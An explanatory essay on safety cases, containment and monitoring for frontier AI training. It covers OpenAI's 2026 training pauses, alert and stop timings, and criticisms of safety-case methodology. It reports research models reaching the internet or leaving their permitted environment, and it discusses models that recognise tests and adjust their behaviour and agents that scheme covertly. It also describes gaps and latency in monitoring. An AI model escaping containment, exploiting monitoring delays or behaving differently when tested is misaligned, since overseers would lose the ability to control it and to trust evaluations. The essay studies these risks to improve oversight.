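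The safety argument for testing a model's capabilities in containment is partly circular. The test is meant to find out how capable the model is, but the containment is adequate only if the model is not too capable for it. A developer therefore needs evidence about the containment that does not depend on guessing the test's result.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Besides the July incident, OpenAI cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had a safeguard that did not cover all the activity that mattered. It disclosed that its monitoring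 had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

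By November OpenAI could stop its models faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stopped automatically if a monitor detected that a model in training had reached the internet. The automatic stop probably saves more time, because under the August rules most of the delay could come before anyone gave an instruction to stop.

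Pausing is a better fallback for a training run than for a vehicle halfway across a junction, because a model that produces no output takes no further action. But pausing does not undo earlier actions. A password the model has already copied to another computer will still be there.

A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

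OpenAI had already described stronger network isolation in August, so the September failure is a good reason to treat any new containment claim as an assumption that needs its own monitor. Checking that all internet access is barred is simpler than deciding which connections are harmless. The post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* also demands that companies publish the criteria for adequate safeguards before they judge whether they have met them. It warns that safeguards may hold for a few months and then fail against a much more capable model.

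### What OpenAI's guidelines require

OpenAI published its training guidelines on 28 September, during the second pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

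The documentation must cover alignment, containment and monitoring. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that developers should track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and should keep tamper-proof records of training, evaluations and internal use. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run.

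Individual vetoes prevent a majority from overruling one worried reviewer. They are less useful against an unwritten assumption, because all the reviewers read the same case and may all miss it. The dissent is more promising here, because its author's job is to look for what is missing.

A dissent is useful only if people feel free to write it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni report that the handling of their dismissal from OpenAI made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. This is their side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. OpenAI could provide better evidence either way by publishing how often a dissent has changed or stopped a run.

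The guidelines are most specific about what happens when something goes wrong. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. Under the August rules, staff decided whether to pause a run, so it could have continued if they were absent or overwhelmed. The automatic pause prevents this, but it does not help if somebody acknowledges the alert and then misjudges it.

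OpenAI also wants a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the safety case. This has the same effect as treating a claim as unsupported while a defeater is outstanding. Training stops while people investigate, even if no one has yet proved the assumption false.

Finding the affected runs may be difficult, since a misaligned model may have written other models' training data or graded their answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to trace every later use of such a model. OpenAI also wants the leaders in charge of a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That could encourage them to work carefully, but also to play down problems.

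Even if a developer follows all of these rules, a safety case written before a training run has to rely on evidence from earlier or smaller models, because the model it covers does not exist yet. OpenAI did smaller-scale training in August before deciding whether to proceed with its largest run. Relying on such evidence assumes that the larger run will not produce dangerous behaviour that the smaller ones lacked, and OpenAI's own remark about new complexity gives reason to doubt that. The case therefore has to depend mainly on containment, monitoring and stopping in time.

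### Keeping the case up to date

A plan to pause affected runs requires a quick way to find which claims a new discovery affects. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which link claims to safety performance indicators like those used for autonomous vehicles. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the system flags the claims that depend on it for people to review.

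For Anthropic's classifiers, the indicator could be the share of conversations they classified, with a threshold of 100%. It would have flagged the contractor traffic at once if the count of conversations included that traffic. OpenAI applied a similar rule in August. It concluded on the 7th that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

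Linking claims to indicators keeps a safety case consistent with the latest measurements, but it doesn't show that the original argument was sound. It also works badly when models can recognise tests, because a fall in a model's failure rate may mean either that the model has become safer or that it has become better at recognising tests.

### Assessing whether anyone understands the case

Frequent revision also creates a risk that the people responsible for a safety case will stop understanding it, even if it remains coherent. The risk is greater if AI writes much of the text. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers assess this understanding directly.

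Their method starts with an Understanding Basis, a document that explains why the available understanding is enough for the decision. Its argument must be coherent and grounded in evidence, and must explain any conflict with outside knowledge. It must also show that its "felicitous falsehoods" are true enough. These are simplifications that people know are inaccurate but find useful. A braking calculation might treat the town's streets as flat, which is harmless if the slopes are gentle.

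Whether a simplification is true enough depends on the decision. "Our tests resemble real use" might be true enough for a trial with 50 employees, whose work the developer can check, but not for a release to millions of people. The same safety case could therefore support the trial but not the release, even though the model is the same.

The decision-maker also writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make this decision. To support the claim, they have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise what they know about the system, the safety argument, the decision and its framing. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. A reviewer could ask them which claims would fail if the classifiers stopped running, a question that someone who had read only the conclusion would struggle to answer.

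Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write its product software. They considered the risk of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims. They challenged a claim about taking the agent out of service by asking how long a response would take, whether the agent's capabilities might grow in the meantime, and what would happen to products already shipped, since withdrawing the agent would not remove its code from them.

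The exercise led them to revise the decision, the system and the safety argument, which suggests that the method can find real problems. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish understanding from a rehearsed answer.

### Two criticisms from York

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the engineering behind it. Developers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's record in safety-critical industries. That record comes from a process that starts with design, so it doesn't support a document written after the model is finished. In aerospace, an engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one step in that process. Many AI safety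 cases instead argue that a model is safe because its developer has found nothing wrong with it.

They warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision that has already been made. A useful case would influence earlier choices, such as how to train a model to be less able to help with biological weapons, or whether to build one whose reasoning people can't follow. They also object to a published example that attaches test evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The example omits the reasoning that should connect the two, which is where an assumption about the tests would have to appear.

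The criticism is strongest against cases that consist mainly of test results, because a model that recognises tests can undermine all of that evidence at once. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen, however, will not gain that knowledge by recognising a test. OpenAI's guidelines meet part of the criticism by requiring an argument before training continues. The comparison with engines is limited, because nobody can yet trace a model's honesty to particular training decisions as confidently as an engineer can trace a turbine blade's strength to its alloy and shape.

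In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts that developers could simply adopt the established methods. Safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary around the parts of the world that the designer is responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. The engineers then specify the operational design domain. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions, which are also the subject of agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents and their goals.

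It is difficult to define the boundary of the system in a safety case for a coding agent. The system might include only the model, or also its tools, its monitors and all the copies running at the same time. If the agent helps to train its successor, some of its effects will appear in a model that its own safety case does not cover.

The operating domain raises a harder problem. A map and a timer keep the delivery vehicle within its permitted streets and hours, and neither depends on how good the obstacle detector is. But an agent that can find weaknesses in software may be able to leave its permitted environment, as OpenAI's models did in July. The claim that the model operates only inside the test environment therefore depends on how its abilities compare with the strength of the containment, so a safety case has to argue for the claim and can't simply list it as context.

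Some safety cases can be written without waiting for better theory. If a model only sorts a charity's letters and has no tools or network connection, an engineer can describe its boundary and its domain today. Both become harder to describe as a model gains abilities and access, so they are least settled for the systems that could do the most damage.

### Is an imperfect case worth writing?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes a policy under which companies could deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without agreed principles, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies might then continue dangerous development with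 the auditors' approval. Checks on deployment would also not stop thieves from stealing a model before its release. Westover would prefer to restrict AI development now while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

A safety case can also be useful as something to criticise. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. One of his examples is a problem too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. Anyone who has to write down the step from tests to deployment can calculate that, even after 3,000 clean tests, a service handling a million tasks a day could still have almost 1,000 failures a day. However, asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning, according to the same page.

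Anthropic's reports provide some evidence for both views. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of them at first but now values them, partly because the company disclosed mistakes it did not have to reveal. Outsiders can ask how the classifiers stayed off for eleven months only because Anthropic disclosed this. But the company had issued its February ratings without noticing the gap, so writing an assessment does not guarantee that anyone will check what it depends on.

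Developers have a stronger reason to write down a safety case's assumptions than to treat the finished document as permission to proceed. Critics can challenge a written assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If the developer can't defend the assumption, it can still restrict the model's tools, users and network access so that safety depends less on it.

An auditor who has to approve or stop a model also needs a standard to judge it by. OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed levels of capability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.
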